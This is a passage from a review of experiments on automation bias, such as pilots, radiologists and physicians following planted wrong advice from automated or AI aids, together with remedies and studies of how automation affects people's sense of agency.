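| Aid gives the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid is silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events with the aid than without it, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events the aid got wrong. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, these students would have been better off without the aid.

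Users guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so excessive trust doesn't seem to explain the errors. However, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka used a written scenario to find out whether people who follow wrong advice fail to check it or check it and ignore what they find. She asked 70 students to imagine being a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated trouble in the other. She told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, varied those figures, and asked which engine they would shut down. The students generally chose whichever source was more reliable and had no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who follow bad advice in the simulator mostly haven't checked the gauges, but the students had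 no time pressure and nothing else to do, so the result is not conclusive.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) used a simulator to test 25 pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots missed about 55% of the planted automation failures that they had to notice unprompted. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported that they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

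Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt more accountable checked more, but they found this only when they went back over the data. The experiment did not control who felt accountable, so the feeling may not be what made pilots check; careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to keep supervisors alert just by telling them that they will have to answer for what happens. Pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an investigator can't rely much on a pilot's sincere statement that they checked.

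### Where the attention goes

The volunteers in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment had other work to do, but a supervisor with no other work can still get distracted by their own thoughts. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly approaches in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was doing more and they didn't need to interact with it. They tended to spend the spare time thinking about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

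Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander because they trust the machine. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory each supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles on two separate days. On one day the autopilot chose the wrong side for 27 of 67 groups of obstacles, and on the other day for only five. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen asking the volunteers where their attention was.

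The volunteers trusted the unreliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered just as much. Their minds wandered more as time went on, with thoughts unrelated to the task rising from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds had wandered, people also rated the task as less demanding and had smaller pupils, which fits with taking in less from the screen. With only sixteen people, the study may have missed a small effect of reliability. Still, making a machine less trustworthy, or warning people about it, might not keep their minds on it.

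These volunteers nonetheless caught most of the errors: about 87% of the unreliable autopilot's 27 and 92% of the more reliable one's five. (The paper's text assigns these figures to the wrong conditions, but only the unreliable autopilot made 27 errors.) They had one main task, and an orange circle alerted them when the drone came too close to an obstacle. The experiment is better evidence about how people's minds wander during monitoring than about whether this makes them miss failures.

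Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs of drifting attention in people's eyes. Twelve volunteers, again not pilots, watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it had followed a rule. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

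The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits. In the seconds before the change, they had also moved their eyes less and rested them longer in one place. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, a sign of tiredness that appeared whether or not they had just had a long wait. A system that watched the crew's eyes might therefore be able to tell a disengaged pilot from a sleepy one. But the researchers could predict from eye movements alone whether a response would be fast or slow only 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing, which is far too inaccurate for a cockpit alarm.

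The volunteers' judgements were about 90% correct regardless of the wait. But Ficarella and colleagues excluded trials in which the volunteer gave no response. The volunteers had presumably missed the change in some of these trials, so the analysis doesn't show whether long waits make people miss more changes.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 that closely resembles the mammogram scene. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which let the radiologists build some trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects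 doctors' diagnoses.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the program's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Testing these radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore have made the novices look as safe as the experts.

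No radiologist rated the images without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly unaided, good suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and bad ones lowered it by about 40. If their unaided accuracy was 40%, the figures would be reversed.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the unaided level. Wrong advice therefore seems to do harm, rather than just fail to help.

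Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make it harder to resist. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases with a model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Sánchez sees this as a sign that AI training does not fully protect doctors, but counts it among the weaker evidence. All the physicians had the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped. It also had no comparison group working without AI.

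Agreement with a wrong machine also doesn't prove that the machine caused the error, because the same features of a case may mislead both a doctor and a program. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to distinguish shared errors from those the machine caused. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

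When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The remaining difference of 17 points may be due to the assistant, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09), which isn't surprising with only 13 doctors.

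Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

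### People who follow or work after robots

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. Once each person was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the person came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they hadn't used, but they could also have left the way they came in.

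All 26 participants followed the robot, including everyone who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, some people followed its directions towards a dark room that was mostly blocked by furniture.

Following the robot was a commission error in the follow-up, where people could see that the route was bad. It is harder to call it an error in the main experiment, because the robot was labelled as an emergency guide and someone in a smoky building might reasonably assume that it was leading them to an exit they didn't know about. Some people may also have guessed that the emergency was part of the experiment and that they were supposed to follow. Still, seeing the robot make a mistake did not stop people from relying on it in a different, more urgent task.

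In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch studied people who work after a robot on a production line. They asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures were blurred except where the person moved the mouse, so the researchers knew which parts each person had inspected. Half of them worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot, which they could see and hear, had already checked the boards.

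The robot worked well at first but later missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and spent about the same time searching. The people who worked after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without really noticing them.

This is a problem for a hospital that wants to verify oversight by recording whether a radiologist opened every image or a surgeon kept their eyes on the screen, because both could pass the check and still miss things. However, the participants were novices, and one missed defect out of five is a modest effect.

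### Is it a mistake to check so little?

Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Even a supervisor who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because they sometimes have to look away.

A simple calculation shows why the ideal amount of checking can be low. Let *p* be the chance that the machine has failed since the last check, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the failure in time, *L* the harm this would avoid, and *c* the cost of checking, including whatever else the supervisor could have done with the time. A check is worthwhile if

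*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If engineers make the machine a thousand times more reliable, *p* falls by a factor of a thousand and *c* stays the same. Unless a failure would be disastrous, the supervisor should now check less. They will then miss a larger share of a much smaller number of failures. For example, a supervisor who catches 90 out of 100 failures a year misses ten. If a better machine fails only twice a year and they catch one, their detection rate drops from 90% to 50%, but they miss only one failure.

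This is a strong objection to any experiment that reports only how many failures people missed, and it fits some of the results quite well. Skitka's students got more right with the aid than without it, and they followed the more reliable source when someone told them which it was. The volunteers who had an unpredictable routine watched it more effectively, as they should have.

But other results are difficult to explain as a sensible way to divide attention. If Skitka's students had stopped checking the gauges to concentrate on something else, they should have got better at something else. Their tracking was no better than that of students without the aid, and they didn't find the task any easier. The students without the aid tracked the target and still noticed 97% of the critical events. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who missed so many failures had a routine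 that was constantly unreliable, so they had good reason to keep checking. In Cymek and colleagues' experiment, the people working after the robot put full effort into checking but found less.

A bored supervisor who lets their mind wander may be making good use of their own time, but the passengers' interests also count, and they would judge it differently because they could be harmed if the supervisor misses a failure.

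To settle the question, an experimenter would have to record each check, work out in advance how many checks the situation called for, and compare the two. Dietrich Manzey's group did something close to this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008). In a simulated process plant, 24 participants received automatic diagnoses of faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look at to verify each diagnosis, and the participants looked at fewer than that. This is better evidence of complacency than a missed failure, although it doesn't establish that every diagnosis was worth verifying fully.

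Another experiment could vary the seriousness of a missed failure and the difficulty of checking within one session, and pay participants accordingly. If people are allocating their attention sensibly, they should check more when a missed failure becomes more serious or checking becomes easier, even if the machine's reliability stays the same. If they are complacent, their checking should follow the machine's recent record and respond much less to these changes. The experiment would be especially useful with pilots or radiologists, whose habits come from years of work with real consequences.

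### Remedies that researchers have tried

Skitka tested two obvious remedies, telling people to check and giving them a colleague, in a second simulator experiment. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

None of this made a significant difference. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. The second student in each pair was busy with multiplication problems, meant to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague who only had to watch might have helped more, but few hospitals or airlines would pay for one, and Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that having other duties is what leads people to miss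 automation failures.

Skitka had more success when she taught students about automation bias, including its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had the ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce. The training may work by making people suspicious of instructions, which wouldn't help when the automation gives none.

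**Exposure to failures in training.** Bahner and colleagues exposed half of their participants to some wrong diagnoses during training and only told the rest that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more afterwards. They still didn't check everything they needed to, and the researchers thought the training might not be enough to prevent errors. In Robinette's experiment, evacuees who had seen the robot fail once still followed it. Perhaps people need to see a machine fail at the same task that they will later supervise. That would favour realistic simulator training, which airlines are already equipped to provide, over general warnings.

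**Deciding before seeing the advice.** A radiologist who writes down an opinion before seeing an AI program's advice has at least looked at the image without help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online volunteers who used an AI program to choose healthier ingredients for meals. In some versions, people had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People liked them less, though, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

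Liu and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for training young doctors, who would state their own reasoning to a supervisor before looking at the AI's answer. They report no trial of it. It might work better with doctors than with online volunteers because doctors care more about the answer, or worse because they are in a hurry. The procedure can't do much for the pilots or the surgeon, who have to follow a process already under way and have no single moment when they could commit to an answer of their own.

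If a program gives its reasons, a doctor may be able to spot a bad one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The others had advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

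Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. Those who saw only the diagnosis or the list had smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning did not help them reject bad advice. Part of the benefit may have come from more accurate advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage was no longer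 significant when the researchers looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format. They point out that this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

The list format led to the worst results when the model's advice was wrong. Radiologists gave the model's top answer as their own in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The result for the list is surprising, because a list gives the reader alternatives to consider. Possibly people assume the thinking has been done because a list looks like a colleague's careful work. However, the model was wrong on different cases in different formats, so the cases may explain some of this difference.

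Training with real examples of failure and requiring an independent judgement have the best support, though both have only been shown to reduce the problem. Unfortunately, instructions to be careful have the worst record, and they are the cheapest remedy and the easiest to put in a manual.

### From planted errors to practice

Planted errors can establish that automation *causes* people to miss things, but they don't reveal how often this happens at work.

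One reason is that planted errors are far too common. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 images, which puts the inexperienced group's overall accuracy at about 62%. If the program had been wrong only 5% of the time, and they had responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, their accuracy would have been about 77%. For the very experienced group, the figures would be about 71% and 80%. The error rate the experimenter chooses therefore strongly affects how harmful the same behaviour looks.

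People would probably check a program less if it were hardly ever wrong, so each error might be more likely to get through than in the experiment. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. Experimenters can't wait that long for a failure, and they can't safely extrapolate to such systems from sessions in which something goes wrong every few minutes.

The cases are also unusual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how a test set in which half the mammograms show cancer affects radiologists. In actual screening, radiologists find cancer in roughly five of every thousand women. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second image will search differently from one who expects to see none all morning, with or without an AI program.

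The low stakes could bias the results in the other direction. Professionals might be more careful in real work, although they would have to stay careful for years rather than an afternoon.

Researchers can get around these problems by planting errors in real work. Airport security services already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A hospital could occasionally add a mammogram with a known cancer, and with the AI's mark removed, to a radiologist's ordinary list, then reveal it before anyone acted on the result. The planted errors would still have to be more frequent than real ones, or the hospital would need years to learn anything. But the radiologist would read at normal speed, among normal images, without knowing which one was the test.

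## Experiments on the feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing what happens. Researchers can count the failures a supervisor misses, but they have to ask people about this feeling or infer it from something else people do. In most experiments on automation and agency, they vary how much of a task the machine does and measure whether the feeling weakens.

### Ratings and judged time

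The simplest way to measure the feeling of being in control is to ask people, after a task, to rate how much they felt in control or how strongly they felt that they caused the result. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, call this kind of report a judgement of agency and distinguish it from the feeling of agency, a more basic awareness of acting that doesn't depend on thinking about it. A rating may not capture that awareness, because people can work out afterwards how much control they must have had, or give the answer they think the researcher wants.

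Intentional binding is an indirect measure intended to avoid this. It is the perceived shortening of the time between a voluntary act and its effect, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. Suppose a tone always sounds 250 milliseconds after a key goes down. People judge the gap to be 200 milliseconds on average when they press the key themselves, and 270 when a device pushes their finger onto it. The 70-millisecond difference is the binding effect. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.) Some researchers instead subtract the real gap from the judged one, which gives −50 milliseconds for the voluntary press.

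Binding can show differences of degree. In one experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, people made a computer beep by pressing a key or by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it. They plainly caused the beep either way, but the binding was stronger when they tapped their arm.

### Supervising an aircraft

Much of the discussion about agency in the cockpit goes back to one small experiment. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of whom had any particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched a simulated aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft appeared in its way. The computer always detected the conflict. The researchers varied who did the rest:

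| Level of automation | Chooses a new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They completed nine trials at each level of automation, three for each delay. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

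With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and gave lower ratings. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average. But when the delay was 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the delay estimates.

The lower ratings are not surprising, since participants contributed less at each step and nothing under full automation. The time estimates are more interesting because participants at the first three levels always started the interval by pressing a button, yet the delay seemed longer to them when the computer had chosen the heading. The comparison with full automation is weaker because participants had no button to press and timed the delay from a light and a sound instead.

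The missing effect at the shortest delay is odd, because other studies had found that binding weakens as the delay gets longer. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people expect a complicated machine to take a while to respond, so binding appears only within a range of delays that suits the task. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and each participant gave only three estimates per combination of delay and automation.

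*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, complicates the earlier findings. It analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key, and on others they had to press the one the computer had chosen. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay between the two. The computer was right more often in some parts of the experiment than in others, and on half of the trials it displayed a confidence level.

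Participants underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds on average with the least reliable version of the computer and by 127 with the most reliable one. By this measure, their sense of agency was strongest with the least reliable version. Reliability had this effect only when the computer displayed its confidence. When it didn't, participants underestimated the delay more if the computer had chosen the key (156 milliseconds) than if they had chosen it themselves (121). This is the reverse of what Berberian and colleagues found when the computer took over the choice of heading.

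Vantrepotte and colleagues think that people put more mental effort into working with an unreliable assistant, and that binding reflects this effort. If so, a strong binding effect could mean that someone is working hard to compensate for a bad machine. Participants rated their satisfaction with the unreliable assistant at 39 points, compared with 74 for the most reliable one.

If automation weakens the sense of agency because people can't tell what the machine will do, telling them might restore it. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments by telling people what the system would do next. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, this improved people's sense of agency and their performance, and made the system more acceptable to them. An earlier study by Vantrepotte's group, *Leveraging human agency to improve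 confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, also found a stronger sense of agency when the system gave information about its decision.

The 2023 experiment supports this less clearly. Its abstract links the system that displayed its confidence to a stronger sense of agency, but the analysis found no overall effect of the display on binding. The display did improve people's accuracy when they chose for themselves, from 79% without it to 82% with it.

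Knowing what a machine will do next can also make people feel more in control than they are. Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, had two people share control of one body in virtual reality. Participants were good at estimating how much control they had, but they significantly overestimated their agency when they could anticipate the body's movements. A display of the autopilot's next turn could have the same effect on a crew. The display would still be worth having, because it would give the crew a chance to intervene before the autopilot turns.

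*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites earlier work in which automation reduced pilots' sense of control, but the detailed experiments used simplified displays and volunteers who were not professional pilots. Airline pilots might feel more in control of an autopilot because they chose its settings and know it well, or less in control because they know what it is like to fly by hand.

### Sharing control with a robot

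The clearest evidence from robotics concerns a robot arm designed to help people who have difficulty using their own. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to guide such an arm to a small can with a joystick. The computer knew where the can was and blended its own command with the person's:

movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

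When α is 0, the person steers alone. At 0.25, the robot contributes a quarter of the blend, and at 1 it decides the direction completely. The researchers tested five settings: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The person had some real control even at 1, because they controlled the speed at every setting and the arm stopped if they let go of the joystick.

Participants rated how much the arm obeyed them, whether they felt in control of it, whether it moved as they intended and whether they were causing its movement. As the robot's share rose, all four ratings fell and the arm took a shorter path. Across all trials, a higher sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52), so Collier and colleagues see a possible trade-off between agency and performance.

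The robot was programmed to take the straightest route, so giving it a larger share of control would shorten the path whatever people felt. The result therefore doesn't show that feeling in control made anyone steer badly. Some trials combined a nearly straight path with an agency rating above neutral, which suggests that a designer could get much of the benefit of a shorter path without taking away the feeling of control.

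In a second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. They steered entirely alone, the setting that had given them the most agency, in fewer than 5% of the 192 trials, and chose settings near full assistance in about 20%. In just over half of the trials, α averaged about 0.5, but the dial started there, so many participants may have left it alone.

The volunteers in the 2025 study came from the general population, so its findings may not apply to disabled users who depend on such an arm every day. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries found a fully autonomous arm much less effort to use but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control at the end.

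**Help that raises the sense of agency.** Other experiments have found that people can feel more in control when a machine helps them. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people, 30 in each of two experiments, to use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced their errors by a set percentage. At 90% automation, for example, someone 100 pixels off target would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. At full automation, the cursor followed the target perfectly whatever they did.

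At 33% automation, people felt significantly more in control than when unaided. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from the unaided level. At 95% and above, they felt less in control than when unaided, even though they thought they were performing better than ever. Their sense of control also fell when the computer made their errors 66% larger.

The sense of agency doesn't always fall steadily as automation rises. It can rise at first, probably because people take credit for good results. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to preserve it. They acknowledge that the turning point at about 90% is probably specific to their task. Participants also didn't know they were being helped, although the team cites another study in which people felt more in control of an assisted task even after being told about the help.

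A common theory of agency may explain why the robot arm gave a different result. According to this theory, people feel in control when the result of their action matches what they predicted. A cursor that follows the bar a little better than expected is still roughly where the person was trying to put it. But when someone pushes the joystick left and the arm moves forward, the mismatch is obvious. Collier and colleagues found that agency was lower when the angle between the commanded direction and the arm's actual direction was larger. People reaching for a can may also care very little whether the arm's path is straight, so the robot's main improvement, a straighter path, might not have felt like success to them.

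This would matter for the design of surgical robots. A robot that steadies the surgeon's hand might strengthen the surgeon's sense of agency, while one that moves the needle away from where the surgeon is aiming might weaken it, even if both did the same share of the work.

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted by itself. They also cared more about keeping their sense of agency when they saw the task as risky. The sample was small, mostly young women recruited at one American university, and they were not working with a robot day to day.

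### Surgeons and radiologists

There is very little direct evidence about clinicians. The closest experiment, reported in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026), simulated robotic surgery. Twenty volunteers, whose experience with remote control ranged from none to advanced, used a hand controller to guide a ring along a bent wire without the two touching. The ring was attached to a simulated arm of the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot. Sometimes the controller gently pushed the volunteer's hand back towards the wire.

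With the simpler of two kinds of guidance, volunteers touched the wire 21 times on average, compared with 32 without guidance, and finished in 75 seconds instead of 96. Their average agreement with the statement that they felt in full control also rose, from −0.30 to +0.25 on a scale from −3 to +3, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result fits the idea that help with a person's own movement can preserve or raise the sense of agency. Varga and colleagues don't describe the volunteers as surgeons, and they warn against treating the task as a test of surgical skill. The volunteers also had only a flat screen, without the depth that a surgeon sees, so they may have relied more on the guidance.

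Reviews of robotic surgery mostly give reasons why agency should matter. *Sense of Agency and Skills Learning in Virtual-Mediated Environment* argues that surgeons need to experience the robot's arms as extensions of themselves. *Sensory substitution increases robotic surgical performance* (Cesari, Melfi and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence that this experience, which includes agency, helps explain how surgeons manage without a sense of touch. It found eight studies of surgeons who used sight or other cues in place of touch, but none had investigated whether this experience played a role.

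*Losing touch*, a 25-month field study of the da Vinci robot, found that surgeons felt the robot both extended and reduced what they could do with their bodies. The da Vinci moves as the surgeon's hands direct it, so a surgeon who stands beside a robot that sews by itself is in a very different position, closer to that of Berberian's volunteers at the highest levels of automation.

It is doubtful that these experiments are comparable to a radiologist's work, because the effect of a diagnosis may come weeks later. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) examined related attitudes, namely how the design of an AI system affects physicians' trust in it and whether they feel it threatens their professional identity. But a doctor could feel threatened by a program and still feel entirely responsible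 for the diagnosis. The claim that automation reduces clinicians' sense of agency is therefore inferred from studies of other people doing other tasks.

### Automation and risk-taking

A weaker sense of agency might also change how people behave. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied this with a game in which students inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money but adds risk, because the balloon bursts at an unpredictable point and the student then loses the money for that balloon.

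In the first of three experiments, 55 students stopped at an average of about 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon by hand and 14.8 when the computer did it for them. These averages, like those below, exclude balloons that burst. The difference may have little to do with agency. Students decided on each pump when they inflated the balloon by hand, but they had to interrupt the computer in time, so they may have stopped it earlier to leave a margin.

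The second experiment is more informative. The computer did the pumping in every condition, and the 43 students could always stop it. The conditions differed only in how the inflation started: students could press any key whenever they liked, press a specified key whenever they liked, press a specified key on cue, or wait for it to begin. This didn't affect when the balloon would burst, but their average sense of control fell steadily from 5.1 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale as they had less choice in starting the inflation.

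The students' behaviour changed much less. They stopped at an average of 21.7 pumps when they could choose the timing but not the key, 21.2 when they pressed on cue, and 20.5 when the inflation started by itself. If every bursting point was equally likely, 32 pumps would have earned the most on average, and stopping at 20.5 instead of 21.7 would have reduced their expected earnings by only about 3%. Students who could choose both the key and the timing felt the most control, but Chen and Zhang report no significant difference in pumps between that condition and any other.

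In the third experiment, a warning sometimes appeared when the balloon was about half full. The 51 students felt more in control and pumped more when the warning was more reliable. But a reliable warning also gave them useful information about how much they could pump, so pumping more was sensible regardless of how in control they felt.

Chen and Zhang argue from a statistical analysis that the sense of agency explains the whole effect of the level of automation on risk-taking, and part of the effect of reliability. The data can't support a claim this strong, because the students rated their control after each balloon, and a long, successful inflation may have made them feel in control. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the feeling of control on its own and see whether risk-taking changed too.

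These students became slightly more cautious, although people worry that operators who feel detached from a machine will become careless. The finding may not carry over to pilots, because the students were betting small sums of their own winnings, and a pilot who feels detached is more likely to fail to act than to take a risk.

### What intentional binding measures

Critics of intentional binding doubt that it has anything to do with intention. People may perceive any two events as closer in time when they believe that one caused the other. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains that in this alternative, known as causal binding, the brain pulls together events that it takes to have a common cause. Voluntary actions would then produce binding only because they are obvious causes.

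To separate the effects of causation and intention, researchers need a case with a clear cause and no intention. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, created one in virtual reality. They matched what people saw and when they saw it, and found binding of the same size whether or not people had acted intentionally. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence in favour of the existence of ‘intentional’ binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that were about equally predictable, and found no evidence for a binding effect specific to intention.

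The dispute is unresolved. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, questioned the results of Suzuki and colleagues and ran a replication study. Both sides could also be partly right, if intention has an effect of its own that is small or appears only under some conditions.

Binding is also unsuitable for assessing one person, so an airline couldn't use it to check whether a particular pilot felt in control. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* examined the individual results behind the usual averages. In one dataset 15 of 35 people, and in another 11 of 20, had an average shift opposite to the predicted direction for either the action or its outcome.

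The criticism of binding affects some experiments more than others. Vantrepotte and colleagues measured agency only through binding in 2023, so if the critics are right, the results may not reflect the feeling of control at all. Berberian and colleagues also collected ratings, which fell with automation, and that finding doesn't depend on what the time estimates mean. The ratings and time estimates matched closely, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because participants' real causal contribution was also changing and could have caused both to change. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, already interpreted the time estimates as a sign that automation had weakened people's perception of cause and effect.

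The studies of the robot arm, the cursor, the surgical simulation and the balloons all used ratings, so the dispute doesn't affect them, though they are still open to the usual problems with ratings. Overall, there is good evidence that automation can make people feel less in control, but much weaker evidence that it changes some deeper experience, beyond what people know about their own contribution.

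### Whether the feeling matters

A surgeon who watches a robot sew and feels that the stitches are not their own work is mostly right. If the surgeon is alert and able to stop the robot, and the patient does well, it is hard to see what harm the missing feeling has done. Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to feel in control, and the surgeon can accept being held accountable without feeling that they made each stitch.

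A sense of agency that is too strong may be more dangerous. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* found that people felt more in control of an automated object when it responded to their actions in ways unrelated to the task. A manufacturer could use this to make operators feel involved without giving them more control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* acknowledges that creating such illusions raises ethical questions, but suggests weighing these against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. That benefit would have to be large, because operators who overestimate their control may not ask for more or prepare for it to fail.

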